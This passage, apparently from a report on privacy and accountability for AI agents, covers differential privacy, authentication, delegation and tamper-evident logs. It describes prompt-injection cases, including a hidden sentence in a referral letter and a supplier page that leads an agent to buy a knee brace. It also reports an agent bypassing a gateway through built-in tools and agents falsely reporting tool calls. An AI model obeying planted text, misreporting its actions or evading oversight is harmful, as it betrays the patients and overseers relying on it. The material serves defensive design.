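With δ near zero, the formula also limits what an attacker can conclude about membership. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model are the earlier odds multiplied by

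P(model | record included) / P(model | record left out)

and differential privacy keeps this ratio at or below e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore reach a probability of at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, that is about 73%. At ε = 8, it is over 99.9%, so the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. The limit also depends on how strongly the attacker suspected the answer beforehand. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but 97% at ε = 8. These are upper limits for the best possible attack, and real attackers may fall far short of them. A model with a high ε may therefore leak little in practice, but the developer needs to show this by testing.

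To train a model this way, software calculates how each example would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of any single example but also obscures some of what the developer wanted the model to learn.

As of October 2025, the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy was Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. The largest model in the email experiments has more than 600 times as many. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2, which corresponds to a limit of 88% on the certainty of an attacker who starts with even odds. Google's researchers took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary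 Gemma model they compared it with.

VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, and scored 52% against 71% on easy science questions. *VaultGemma* rates the model as about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. The poor trivia score is expected, because limiting the influence of each training example makes it hard for a model to learn facts that appear in only a few examples. For a clinic, those might include facts about rare diseases.

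The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For a fact that appears in *k* sequences, the limit weakens from ε to roughly *k* × ε. Seven copies would raise the limit from 2 to 14, which puts the ceiling above 99.999%. A patient with one letter in the training data would have much better protection than a patient with forty. A vendor could treat everything about one patient as a single record, but would have to add more noise to reach the same ε.

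Developers can instead apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune. This protects the notes that a vendor adds but not the pretraining data, and Google's researchers warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security. It can also make the model's output worse. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) fine-tuned five models on datasets that included verbal autopsies, accounts of how people died. It calls ε = 5 "moderate" privacy, although that setting allows an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the fine-tuning data to become up to 99.3% certain.

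### Protecting conversations and documents

Vendors mostly use encryption to protect the conversation a patient has today, which differential privacy in training does not protect. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Encrypting the connection stops a stranger on the network from reading the consultation, and encrypting the disk protects stored notes if someone steals it. Neither hides data from a person or program that legitimately holds the key, so an intruder who takes over the vendor's running software can read whatever that software can.

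Access control limits which accounts can open which data. In a clinic that has set its permissions correctly, it would stop a receptionist from reading a neighbour's file, but it wouldn't stop a doctor who is entitled to open the file from gossiping about it. Access control is also less effective when people reach the data through an AI system. If an AI assistant can search every record and the software doesn't check who is asking, the receptionist can use the assistant to get information that the clinic's records program would block.

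Confidential computing protects data while a program is using them. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, the isolated area of a processor that attestation relies on, and the hardware keeps the provider's own administrators from reading its memory. The clinic's software checks the attestation first and sends the consultation only if the expected program is running. The clinic then has some evidence that the consultation is protected, rather than only the provider's promise, but the protection is incomplete. Someone independent has to inspect the approved program, because it might itself log conversations. An observer can still see when the clinic sends requests and roughly how long they are. People with physical access to the machine have defeated such protection, including the researchers who extracted attestation keys from Intel servers. Once the answer reaches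 the clinic, its confidentiality depends on the security of the clinic's own computers.

Every stored copy of a conversation gives an attacker another target. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which servers exposed users' chats and login details. Deleting conversations early is the surest remedy, but it conflicts with keeping logs that identify who did what.

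### Agents that pass information on

An agent can also leak information itself. Kim and colleagues cite incidents in which attackers used prompt injection to access private GitHub repositories and took sensitive data from other systems through malicious attachments and forwarded emails.

The hidden sentence in the referral letter works the same way. It succeeds only because the assistant reads text from outsiders, can open patient notes and can send messages. If the clinic removes any one of these abilities, the notes can't leak by that route. The clinic could, for example, let the assistant send letters only to addresses that staff have already approved. This makes the assistant less useful, and Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between an agent's flexibility and its security.

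Agents can also leak confidential data without an attacker. The assistant might look up a rare drug interaction on the web and include the patient's name in the search. It might save a note about one patient in its memory and use it in a letter about another. The assistant is allowed to read the information in both cases, so a check on what it reads would not catch the leak. Darapaneni and colleagues make this point by distinguishing access control, which governs the data an agent can reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do.

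### When a flow of information is proper

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, is a better guide to what an assistant should send than a list of who may read each file. The theory defines privacy as information moving according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as information staying hidden. It describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it moves.

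Suppose a patient tells the doctor about past depression. The assistant follows the norms of medical care if it includes this in a referral to a psychiatrist, but breaks them if it includes the same sentence in a certificate for the patient's employer, even though it read the same record and the doctor had permission to write both documents. A letter to a physiotherapist about a sprained ankle should probably leave out the depression, even though the physiotherapist also owes the patient a duty of confidence.

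The theory also explains why a model that repeats the Enron addresses creates a privacy problem, even though the addresses have been public for years and are not strictly secret. The employees gave them to colleagues and customers for business. A chatbot that gives them to any stranger who asks moves them into a different setting, on different terms.

Contextual integrity is harder to enforce than a password because someone has to define the norms, and ordinary software can't easily check a letter against them. The norms may also be unsettled, as they are for an assistant that listens to consultations, or they may be bad, as when a profession is used to sharing too much. A clinic can still use the theory's five parts as questions when deciding what the assistant may send. The answers often show that the assistant is including more than the recipient needs.

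### A promise that outsiders could not check

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

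Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If both statements are true, the other group's conversations did not reach the agents through training or the biologists who ran the project. The resemblance between the two groups' findings doesn't show otherwise, because two groups that study similar DNA may well notice the same pattern.

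The Copenhagen team had no good way to test either statement. It could have asked Claude about the enzymes and looked for the team's own words in the answers. A long exact match with unpublished text would have been strong evidence against Anthropic, but finding nothing would not have cleared the company, because a model can train on text without reproducing it. A scientific idea is even harder to trace, since it can pass between people or models without any of the original wording. Evidence of who had opened the transcripts would be in access logs that Anthropic itself keeps. Anthropic couldn't simply publish those logs and its training data, because they may contain other people's secrets.

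An independent auditor could examine both in private, but would have to judge whether the company had handed over everything. Most customers who are promised confidentiality don't get even an audit. The clinic's contract may let it sue if the vendor misuses a consultation, but the clinic would first have to discover the misuse. It can control how much it sends. It can strip names and addresses before the text leaves the building, although a patient with a rare disease may still be recognisable. Alternatively, it can run the model on its own machines and secure them itself.

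## Authentication of users and AI agents

A clinic can keep a patient's notes confidential only if its software can verify who is requesting them. When people work through AI agents, this requires three separate checks: whether the user is who they say they are, whether the service they have reached is the real one, and whether an agent is acting for the principal it names.

A service checks a user by asking for something only that user should have, such as a password, a security key or a face. Passwords are weak because an attacker can collect one through a fake login page and use it on the real site seconds later. A passkey resists this attack. The user's device holds a secret key, the site sends a fresh random number, and the device signs that number together with the address of the site it is visiting. A signature made for a fake site has the wrong address, so the real site rejects it.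 But malware on the user's computer can still wait for the user to log in and then use the open session.

A browser checks a service's identity using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The service presents a certificate that ties its public key to a domain name. Zou, Guo and colleagues point out in *InterSAGE* (2026) that the certificate does not show who built an agent at that address, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. A fraudster can register a plausible domain name and get a valid certificate for it.

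Checking an agent is harder because the service must verify both the agent's identity and whether the named principal gave it this job. According to Zou and colleagues, agents commonly identify themselves by self-declared names or by API keys, which are long passwords for programs. Anyone who copies the key can pose as the agent, and the key contains no information about the job.

When all three checks succeed, the service still has to decide what the agent may do. Most problems with delegation start at this step, called authorisation.

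### Booking and paying through an agent

Suppose a patient tells a personal AI agent to book a physiotherapy appointment this week and pay up to $80 for it. The agent books through the clinic's website and passes the payment to a second agent, which a payment company runs. A typical arrangement might use these credentials:

| Step | Credential | What it shows | How authority can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
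| The patient opens the agent's app | Passkey signature | Someone is using the patient's device | Whoever picks up the unlocked phone can use the agent |
| The agent connects to the clinic | The clinic's TLS certificate | The connection leads to that domain name | On a lookalike site, a stranger receives whatever the agent sends |
| The patient lets the agent into the clinic account | Access token from the clinic | The patient approved this app | The token may open medical records as well as bookings |
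| The agent hands over the payment | Signed delegation, or a copy of the token | Who passed on the job and, if signed, its limits | With a copy, the second agent gets all the first one's rights |
| The second agent pays | Stored card or signed payment instruction | The payment company may charge the patient | A stored card may have no $80 limit |

The access token usually comes from OAuth, a standard that lets one app use a user's account on another. Zou and colleagues describe OAuth as designed for a person to authorise an application to use a service. Two agents that deal with each other don't fit this pattern well, because neither is a person and each needs to check the other.

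The patient's $80 limit may exist only as a sentence in the first agent's instructions. The model will probably respect it, but the payment company can enforce the limit only if it receives it in a form it can check. Zou and colleagues propose signed permissions that can become narrower at each stage but never wider. If A₀ is what the patient allowed, A₁ what the first agent received and A₂ what it passed on, the rule is

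A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

where ⊇ means that everything in the set on the right is also in the set on the left. If the first agent tries to pass on a limit of $200, the payment company's software sees that A₂ exceeds A₁ and refuses, whatever anyone has persuaded the model to do. *InterSAGE* is a position paper, and Zou and colleagues have not yet published tests of the design.

A limit of $80 per payment still allows ten payments of $80, so the permission also needs a total, an expiry date and a named recipient. If the patient cancels the job, the cancellation has to reach the payment company as well as the first agent.

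### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within such limits and still work for the wrong party. Suppose the appointment costs $50, and a supplier that sells knee braces through the clinic's website tells AI agents on its page that every physiotherapy patient must also buy a $30 brace. The agent buys one. Every credential is genuine, the money goes to the named clinic and the total is $80. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that uses authority given by one party to serve another. Better authentication would not help, because the request came from the patient's agent.

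Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and documents as a single stream of text. A model follows planted instructions only some of the time, whereas a computer runs whatever code it is given. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that any untrusted text an agent retrieves amounts to executable code. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) hid an instruction in advising notes. Two of their five models never resisted it, and another resisted in 93% of trials.

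The usual remedy is to judge a request by the rights of whoever started it, rather than those of the program that forwards it. When a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant for a record, the assistant should search with the receptionist's permissions. Nguyen and Husain tested a rule of this kind on simulated organisations that keep student records. An agent at one organisation told an agent at another to mark a student as graduated in the second organisation's database. The attempt failed in 15% of trials without any checks and in 71% with all the checks on, including a rule that requests from outside may read records but never change them.

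That rule depends on knowing where a request began, and this information is lost in the knee-brace case. The supplier's sentence is on a page that the patient's agent opened while doing the patient's job, so to any software outside the model, the purchase seems to start with the patient. The payment company could instead show the patient an itemised bill before charging the card. This would take the patient a few seconds and remove some of the convenience of having an agent.

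### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's own incident report, the source of most of what is publicly known about the method.

In June, an engineer on the team that handles Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were and what the engineer worked on. In September, someone posing as a project director at a company that didn't exist contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

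On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes, they had emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, before moving on to others.

The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any wallet's secret key had leaked. The attackers didn't need the keys because they could send withdrawal requests to the service that held them. Valid credentials were no longer evidence that a request came from a Binance engineer.

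Constantin does not explain what the AI tool did. If the attackers used it under the engineer's login, this was impersonation, which the tool could not have detected. If they fed it text that it processed as an authorised instruction, the tool was a confused deputy. In either case, narrower permissions would have limited what the attackers could reach through the tool.

Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs a company that makes software to detect suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had AI. Segal said that none of the other elements, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, required a model. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees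 Were Vibe Coding*, instead blamed staff for vibe coding, which means having an AI write software with little checking. Segal's reading fits the published sequence of events better, since the two break-ins Constantin describes began with a download and a job interview, and neither depended on AI-written code.

There is also no evidence that an AI ran the operation. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) noted that the report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft, and that Binance's account still awaits independent review. The tracing firm Elliptic followed the stolen money through 12,000 wallets and found no sign that AI agents were deciding where to move it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). The thieves' identity is also disputed. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026)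 reported that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it.

### Certificates across a federation

Within one organisation, a central login system can keep track of every agent. When agents from different organisations deal with each other, each organisation needs a way to recognise the other's agents. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each agent holds a secret key, and its identifier is the hash of the matching public key. The agent's organisation issues it a signed certificate that links this identifier to the organisation and to the agent's role.

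Organisations that work together in a federation exchange the public keys they use to check certificates. When a request arrives, the receiver's software checks that the agent signed it, that a federation member issued the agent's certificate, and that the certificate hasn't expired or been revoked. Each member can vouch only for its own agents, so an intruder who takes over one member's certificate system can't create false agents for the others. Further checks compare the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions, and separate rules determine what the agent may do.

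Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack against five models, usually 75 times each. A panel of language models judged whether each attempt had been stopped. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from outside the federation | 53% | 100% |
| Model secretly replaced | 0% | 100% |
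| Approved transfer submitted again | 15% | 75% |
| Hidden instruction in a document | 51% | 52% |
| Private data from two offices combined | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, while success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same (91% and 92%). The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds per request. But the 84% weights every kind of attack equally, and an attacker can choose the kind that works. Against someone who only hides instructions in documents, the share stopped was 52%. The models, including GPT-4o-mini, were also small and old, so current models might refuse more of the attacks unaided. That would change the left-hand column more than the results that reached 100%, because those results come from ordinary code.

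The paper's "stolen certificate" test used a certificate that no member of the federation had signed, so the name could mislead a buyer. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the design does not detect a thief who has copied a valid secret key. An attacker with stolen credentials like those used at Binance would therefore pass until somebody revoked them.

The design also assumes that the computer running an agent correctly reports which model and instructions the agent is using. Nguyen and Husain simulated the whole federation in a single program on one machine, where each organisation checked its own agents. They have released software that lets one organisation check another's agents, but they didn't use it for the results above.

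### Anonymous unless two agencies are compelled

A certificate that names an organisation suits a clinic better than a patient, who may not want every website to know whose agent is contacting it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system meant to let a service confirm that an agent belongs to a verified person without learning who that person is.

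The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity, including their face, and gives the State Information Center a reference number but no name. The center links that number to the public key of the person's agent and issues a credential, which the agent can use to prove to a service that it belongs to a verified person. Neither body can identify an agent's owner alone, because the ministry doesn't know which agents the person has and the center doesn't know who the person is. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to compel the center to give up the number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

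This protects well against a thief or a corrupt official at one agency. If an intruder had a 5% chance of breaching each agency, and the two breaches were independent, the chance of getting both halves would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A government order is different because the same state controls both agencies and can compel them together. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical control would block an improper order, that the person concerned receives no notice, and that no overseer can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse.

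He and colleagues compare their system with two alternatives. In the European Union's digital identity wallet, users decide what to disclose, which protects them from the state but lets them withhold their identity from someone their agent has harmed. In a threshold scheme, cryptography makes it impossible to identify anyone unless a set number of key-holders cooperate. They concede that this would resist abuse better than their own system, although the state would probably appoint the key-holders. They recommend choosing a system according to whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state, and advise against systems like theirs where courts can't restrain the authorities.

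The three people who wrote the paper with He work for state bodies that take part in the system. The paper predates the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no measurements from real use. The four expect a black market in borrowed identities, as in other real-name systems. An agent registered to a paid stand-in would pass every check, and a lawful trace would lead to the stand-in.

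### Official guidance in 2026

In August 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, which sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may accept common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no authority in charge. Federated certificates suit organisations that accept common rules. On the open internet there may be no federation to join, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing elements that other controls depend on. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to any action.

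The technical standards are also incomplete. Nguyen and Husain built on a format for attestation evidence that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published in 2025, but the credential formats they used were still drafts in 2026. Zou and colleagues found that two widely used protocols, one for connecting agents to tools and one for connecting them to each other, did not yet standardise agent identity. No law in China requires anyone to register an agent with the national system, according to He and colleagues.

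### What authentication adds to trust

Evidence from past use counts only if it concerns the same agent. Authentication lets a pharmacy, for example, confirm that a new prescription comes from the agent whose earlier ones were sound. The pharmacy can also refuse an agent that has cheated, but this works only if the agent's owner can't easily return under a new name. Under the Chinese system, a person can link several agents, and a service that bans one may not be able to tell that another has the same owner.

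Authentication also makes limits enforceable. A payment company can hold a patient's agent to an $80 spending limit only if it can tell whose limit applies. The patient can then rely on the agent with less evidence about its judgement, because the agent can lose at most $80. A signed record of the payment may help settle a dispute later.

Authenticating an agent provides no evidence that it will behave well. In Nguyen and Husain's design, the agent's own organisation approves its model and instructions, so the agent would pass partner organisations' checks even if its approved instructions were to favour one drug company's painkiller.

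## Non-repudiation: proving afterwards who did what

Authentication establishes who is making a request now, but disputes usually come later, when somebody has a reason to lie. Suppose a patient of the clinic collapses after taking ten times the right dose of a drug, and the doctor denies approving that dose. The clinic, the vendor and the pharmacy each hold records, and each would prefer someone else to be blamed. Non-repudiation requires evidence that would convince an outsider who trusts none of them.

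### What a signature proves in law and in mathematics

In law, repudiating a signature means denying that one is bound by it. The alleged signer can argue that the signature is forged, that someone obtained it by fraud or threats, or that the person who signed had no authority to do so. A signature on paper does not rule out these arguments in advance, so a court weighs the evidence and may decide either way.

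Cryptographers use "non-repudiation" in a narrower, stricter sense. If a signature matches a public key, its signer had the corresponding secret key, unless someone has broken the mathematics. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to control agents, calls this key-holder non-repudiation and considers it reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the particular effect. The review treats that as an open problem that more cryptography can't solve, because a person approves a task in general terms, a model works out the steps, and the model's reasoning leaves no cryptographic record linking the approval to the steps.

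A valid signature on the disputed prescription therefore has at least three possible explanations. The doctor may have approved the dose, someone else may have used the doctor's key, or the doctor may have pressed "approve" on a screen that showed a different dose. The signature would be valid in all three cases, so the court needs other evidence, such as login records or a copy of what the screen displayed.

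A code made with a shared key proves less still to an outsider. Let *k* be a secret that the doctor's software and the clinic's server both hold, and *m* the prescription. The doctor's software sends *m* together with a short code

t = MAC(k, m)

where MAC stands for message authentication code. The server computes MAC(k, m) for itself and compares the results. A match convinces the clinic, which knows that it didn't make the code. It shouldn't convince a judge, because the calculation that checks the code is the same one that forges it. A digital signature avoids this problem, because the public key that checks it can't make one.

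Shared-key codes are still useful for questions that stay within one organisation. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent's tools attaches such a code to a receipt for every tool call. The language model never has the key, so if it falsely claims to have searched an inbox, it can't produce a valid receipt. But the company that runs the software has the key, so the receipts are of little help to a customer in a dispute with that company. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses shared keys in a gateway, a separate program that checks each user's message and decides whether the agent may act on it. The gateway holds every user's key, so its operator could produce a valid code for a message the user never sent.

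### A log that shows tampering

Signing records one at a time doesn't reveal that somebody has removed one or changed their order. Engineers therefore chain the entries of a log together. Each entry gets a link, which is a hash of the entry's content joined to the previous entry's link. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, write this as

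ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁)

where eⱼ is entry number *j* and ‖ means "joined to". In their design, an independent server signs the opening record and, when the session ends, the last link.

Simple arithmetic can stand in for the hash. Multiply the previous link by 7, add the dose in milligrams and keep the last three digits. Suppose the opening link is 417 and the clinic's assistant sends three prescriptions, for 250, 500 and 100 mg:

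1. 7 × 417 + 250 = 3,169, so the first link is 169.
2. 7 × 169 + 500 = 1,683, so the second link is 683.
3. 7 × 683 + 100 = 4,881, so the third link is 881.

The server signs 881. After the patient's collapse, an administrator changes the second dose in the log from 500 mg to 50 mg.

| Entry | Original dose | Original link | Dose after the change | Recomputed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 mg | 169 | 250 mg | 169 |
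| 2 | 500 mg | 683 | 50 mg | 233 |
| 3 | 100 mg | 881 | 100 mg | 731 |

An auditor who recomputes the links gets 233 for the second entry, but the log has 683, so the check fails there. If the administrator replaces the stored link with 233, the check fails at the third entry, where the auditor gets 731 and the log has 881. If the administrator replaces that link too, the chain is consistent, but it ends in 731 and the server signed 881. Only someone with the server's key can sign the new ending.

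The administrator could easily cheat the toy rule by also changing the third dose to 250 mg, which would bring the last link back to 881. With a real hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry that gives the same link.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) tests this kind of tampering on working software that logs agents' actions on their owner's computer. Zhang submitted five actions, then changed the record of the third directly in the database. The recomputed hash no longer matched the stored one, so the entry failed its check.

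Deletions from the end of a log are harder to catch. Nguyen and Husain chain their log and sign each entry. In their test, the check caught every kind of edit they tried but missed entries removed from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. In the clinic's example, removing the third entry leaves two that are still consistent. Signing the last link closes this gap, but only once the session has ended. A thief with the organisation's signing key could also write a new log that passes every check. Keeping copies of recent links with an outsider helps, because the thief can't change those copies.

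Checking one entry in a long chain means working through many others. Zhang arranges the entries in a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs under the root, it supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels and each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof is 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. The clinic could prove to a court that one prescription is in its log without showing the court anyone else's.

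### Agent non-repudiation

Keita and Homan wrote mainly about scientific fraud, and want conferences to demand proof that the numbers in a paper came from a real computation. They extend the idea to AI agents with a definition of agent non-repudiation. Someone first designates the actions that must be accounted for, such as tool calls, messages and file changes. For every designated action, the log must then contain an entry that binds together

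- the identity of the agent that acted
- the content of the action, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the action's position in the session.

If any party, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of these, a checker must reject the log and locate the altered entry.

Binding the three together prevents someone from combining true facts into a false account. If the clinic could prove only separately that the doctor approved a prescription, that the assistant sent one for 500 mg, and that both happened on Tuesday, the doctor might still have approved a different prescription, or approved this one an hour after it was sent. When several agents work at the same time, there may be no single order of events, so Keita and Homan require only a partial order. They also require each entry to identify the agent that acted and the top-level agent it worked under.

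The definition guarantees only the content that the log recorded, not what the agent would produce if someone ran it again. Playing the same consultation to the assistant a second time would not settle the clinic's dispute, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and even without that randomness, small rounding differences between computers can change a word. The patient's record may also have changed since. The log's 500 mg may therefore be right even if the second run produces 50 mg, and a second result of 500 mg would not rule out tampering with the log. For this reason, Keita and Homan rely on what the software observed at the time.

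A log can satisfy all this and still omit actions, so they also require completeness. Telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a faulty agent may act and skip the entry. The surrounding software must write the entry before it lets the action take effect. Their tool, K-Veritas, does this with a recording step at the point where the agent calls its tools. They acknowledge that such software can't defeat someone who controls the operating system. An operator who owns the machine may have that control, so the tool can't yet provide all the protection against operators that the definition requires.

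### Who should keep the record

Usually, the agent or the company running it records the agent's behaviour. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that a compromised agent can leave things out, and a company with something to hide can rewrite the record before the agent's owner sees it. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. In the clinic's case, the pharmacy's computer would sign a receipt for every prescription it receives. A hijacked assistant couldn't forge a receipt, because it doesn't have the pharmacy's key.

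Other designs put the signature elsewhere. In Zou and colleagues' design, a protected part of the agent's own software signs each action. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) uses a gateway that forwards requests to outside models and signs a record of which model it used and what it charged. Attestation lets the customer check which program the gateway is running.

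| Who keeps the record | Proposal | Reported time cost | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Zou and colleagues | Not measured | Whoever controls that software |
| The organisation's monitor | Nguyen and Husain | 0.024 ms to add an entry; 0.174 ms with all their security checks | The organisation |
| A program on the owner's computer | Zhang | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action (median) | Anyone with full control of the computer |
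| A gateway with shared keys | Kodathala | At most 0.03 ms per decision | The gateway's operator |
| An attested gateway | Wang and Tian | 0.442 ms (95th percentile, one request at a time) | Someone who defeats the attestation |
| The service that receives the request | Figuera | 0.45 ms to create a receipt; 0.28 ms to check it (medians) | The service |

The times cover different operations on different machines, so they don't show which design is fastest. Figuera's times also leave out the trip to a public log, because the tests used a mock log on the same laptop. But a model typically takes seconds to answer, so every time in the table is negligible by comparison. A buyer should therefore choose by the last column. The pharmacy has little reason to lie about what the clinic's assistant sent, unless the pharmacy itself dispensed the wrong dose.

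*VCT* (2026) reduces the need to rely on either side alone by having the user's device and the provider both sign each new state of a chatbot conversation. Neither can later deny what both have confirmed, and falsifying the record would take both of them or someone with both keys.

Figuera's receipts are about half a kilobyte each, because they contain hashes of the request and the reply instead of the text. The hashes disclose little, but the clinic has to store the text of the prescription separately. If it loses the text, it can still prove that the pharmacy received something, but not what the dose was. The public log's operator might also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass their checks. The largest obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts. Figuera sees no reason why they would at present, and estimates adoption in 2026 at zero.

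### A stolen key, a misled agent and a missing entry

Suppose someone copies the pharmacy's secret key on Monday and the pharmacy revokes it at noon on Thursday. The thief can put any date inside a forged receipt, so Figuera's design relies on when the public log received it. Anything logged from noon on Thursday onward is invalid, and the pharmacy's older receipts remain valid. Receipts the thief logged between Monday and noon on Thursday also pass the software's checks. To separate them from the genuine ones, the pharmacy needs evidence from outside the system, such as its stock records.

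The law has to determine who bears the loss in the meantime. Treating every valid signature as conclusive would make a doctor answer for a thief's prescriptions, but accepting every claim of theft would let careless doctors disown their mistakes. The cryptography gives no reason to prefer either rule. A clinic can settle part of the question beforehand in its contracts, for example by requiring staff to report a lost key within a day.

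In the knee-brace case, the supplier's web page misled the patient's agent into buying a brace. Nobody stole anything, and the agent signed the order with its own key. The signature therefore proves that the patient's agent placed the order, and the supplier will point to it when the patient asks for the money back.

A fuller log would help the patient. If the designated actions include reading web pages, the entry just before the purchase contains the supplier's sentence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also describes a protocol that signs the person's original authorisation and every later delegation. A judge could then compare "book an appointment" with the purchase of a brace and see how they differ. The patient still couldn't deny that the agent bought the brace, but would have good evidence that the supplier caused the purchase. A supplier who planted the instruction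 would probably struggle to hold the patient to the sale.

Some actions never reach the log. Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent systems and left the agents' built-in tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool, bypassing the gateway. An auditor who read only the gateway's log would have found every entry valid and no trace of the action. Actions also go unrecorded under Figuera's scheme if the agent uses a service that issues no receipts. A missing entry is therefore evidence that nothing happened only if the agent could not have acted without creating one. Kodathala's remedy is to keep passwords and API keys in the gateway, so that the agent can use them only for calls the gateway has authorised. The operator still has to switch off the built-in tools.

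A log may also record actions that never happened. Zhang's software records what an agent says it did and checks only that the report has the right format. The entry proves that the agent made the report at that point in the sequence, which is useful if the report turns out to be false.

### A company that disowned its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the website, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

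The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Moffatt produced a screenshot of the conversation, and an Air Canada employee had already conceded in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words", so Moffatt didn't need cryptographic evidence to prove what the chatbot wrote. Air Canada argued instead that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

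The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It did not enforce the answer as a contract, and its decisions don't bind other courts. In two later cases elsewhere, neither about a promise to a customer, courts also declined to shield companies from claims about their software. In July 2024, a US federal judge let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group.

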